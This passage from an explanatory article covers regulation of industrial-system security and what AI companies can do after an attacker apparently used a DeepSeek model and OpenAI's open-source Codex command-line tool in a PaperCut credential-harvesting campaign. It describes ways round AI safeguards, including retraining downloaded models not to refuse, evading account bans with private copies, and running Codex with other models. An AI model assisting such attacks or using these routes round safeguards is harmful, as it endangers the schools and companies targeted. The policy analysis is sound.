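NIST is revising that second guide. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) invited suggestions in January, and a draft followed in September, with comments due by 30 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the current edition is still Stouffer, Pease and colleagues' *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The guide is voluntary but has some influence. Industrial Defender, which sells security for industrial systems, calls it one of the most widely referenced guides of its kind.

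The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places binding duties on manufacturers, not shops. Logan explains that since 11 September 2026 makers of connected products have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in a product or that a severe security incident has affected it. Broader requirements for secure design follow in December 2027. The reporting duty began two weeks after PaperCut's warning and a month before the supermarket attack. It may help authorities warn others sooner, but it doesn't oblige a store to take an old controller offline.

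### What AI companies can do

GreyNoise writes that attackers are using a variety of language models "despite" the safeguards on leading American ones. The PaperCut campaign didn't test those safeguards, because the attacker used a DeepSeek model. The attacker may have chosen DeepSeek to avoid the safeguards or because of its price, but there is no evidence either way.

An AI company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, but much of the attacker's early work looked like a defender's. Security researchers also compared the patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut and reproduced the attack on test servers, and they used the results to warn customers. A model that refused all such requests would hinder them too. Harvesting credentials from hundreds of schools and companies is easier to recognize as a crime, but by then the attacker was using ordinary programs for much of the work,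 and these could keep running even if a model refused to write them again.

Refusals are also less dependable once people can download a model, because they can retrain their own copy not to refuse. DeepSeek has released many of its models for download. GreyNoise does not say whether this attacker ran a copy privately or used an online service.

Account bans work only when a company runs the model itself. DeepSeek could close the attacker's account if the attacker used its own service, but not if the attacker ran a private copy of the model. A ban can still interrupt a campaign, as Anthropic's did in 2025, but the attacker may open another account or have other models ready, like the attacker in Unit 42's DeepSeek case.

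OpenAI had even less control over the PaperCut campaign. It publishes the code of Codex's command-line version, which people can run on their own computers with other companies' models. The safeguards in OpenAI's models then don't apply, and closing an OpenAI account may not stop the program from working. OpenAI could make future versions accept only its own models, but attackers could keep an old copy or use a similar program. This would also inconvenience the many people who combine different companies' products for legitimate work.

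Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek seems to have commented publicly on the PaperCut campaign as of early December, and GreyNoise's account includes no statement from either company.
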